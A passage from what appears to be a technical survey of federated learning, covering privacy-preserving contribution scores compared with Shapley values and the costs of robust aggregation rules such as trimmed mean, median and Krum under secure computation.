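Jaramillo Velez and colleagues keep all clients in a single sum and have them report measurements instead. Let $M_0$ and $M$ be the shared model before and after the round and $U_i$ client $i$'s share of the change. The client computes

$$\alpha_i = \tfrac12\big[v(M) - v(M-U_i)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(M_0+U_i) - v(M_0)\big],$$

the average of what it adds when it joins last and when it joins first. The Fair-Private score divides the total in proportion to $\alpha_i$. The server sees these measurements but no updates. Every client needs a copy of the validation set, however, and can inflate its own result.

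The Everybody-Else score, which leaves out a client's own report, avoids this. Client $j$ reports how much the others contributed, which equals $G - \alpha_j$, where $G = v(M) - v(M_0)$ is the round's total gain. The reports from everyone except $i$ sum to a constant plus $\alpha_i$. If all clients are honest, the two scores must therefore rank them identically, and their published correlations differ by only about 0.01.

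The table gives rank correlations with the per-round Shapley value for nine clients with uneven data.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Both scores came close to the Shapley ranking with a small fraction of the computation. In a test where the clients had similar data, they also gave a single label-flipping client the lowest score more often than leave-one-out or cosine similarity did.

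A good ranking does not make Everybody-Else a good basis for payment. If the $\alpha_i$ of $N$ clients add up to $G$, client $i$ receives the share

$$\frac{(N-2)\,G + \alpha_i}{(N-1)^2\, G}.$$

With nine clients, one that contributes nothing gets 10.9% of the money, and one that provides the entire gain gets 12.5%. The shares are this close because the constant that stops clients from manipulating their own scores is much larger than the differences between clients. Fair-Private would pay these two clients 0% and 100%, but only if they reported honestly.

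Both scores also require the server to sum the updates, because only then does subtracting $U_i$ from $M$ give the model without client $i$. If the server had used the median, the subtraction would give a model that no group of clients could have produced.

### Robust rules under encryption

More elaborate cryptography can make some robust rules usable again. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) computes the trimmed mean by starting from the ordinary average and removing the $K$ largest and $K$ smallest values. With $K = 1$, the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10 add up to −5.7, and removing −10 and 1.3 leaves 3.0, so the other three average 1.0. This method reveals the extreme values, which may belong to an honest client with rare data.

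*Giskard* (2026) finds the median by counting. For each parameter, participants answer whether their value is at or below a proposed number, and the protocol adds up the answers in secret. In the same example, one value is at or below 0.5 and three are at or below 1, so the median is between those numbers, and further questions narrow the range. A check ensures that every answer is 0 or 1, so a malicious participant can shift a count by at most one, however extreme its update. Added noise protects privacy further but makes the median approximate. In principle, the same search could find a reputation-weighted median if each answer counted according to the client's weight and the check enforced that weight.

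Krum is much more demanding because it compares every pair of clients. *PRoVeFL* (2026) reports that running it privately for 200 clients and a model with only 100,000 parameters took over 26 GB of communication with two servers. Sending the same updates openly would take about 80 MB at four bytes per parameter. The trimmed mean needed less communication than Krum, and FLTrust needed far less than either because it compares each client only with the server's own update. An older protocol reveals the distances between clients' updates to the server, which then runs Multi-Krum, but Xhemrishi and colleagues note that it is unclear what else those distances reveal.

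Even computing a plain sum takes longer when the protocol has to withstand cheating. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) simulated hospitals training a model on recordings of brain activity. Safeguards against malicious participants added computation, communication and time to each round, although training still worked.
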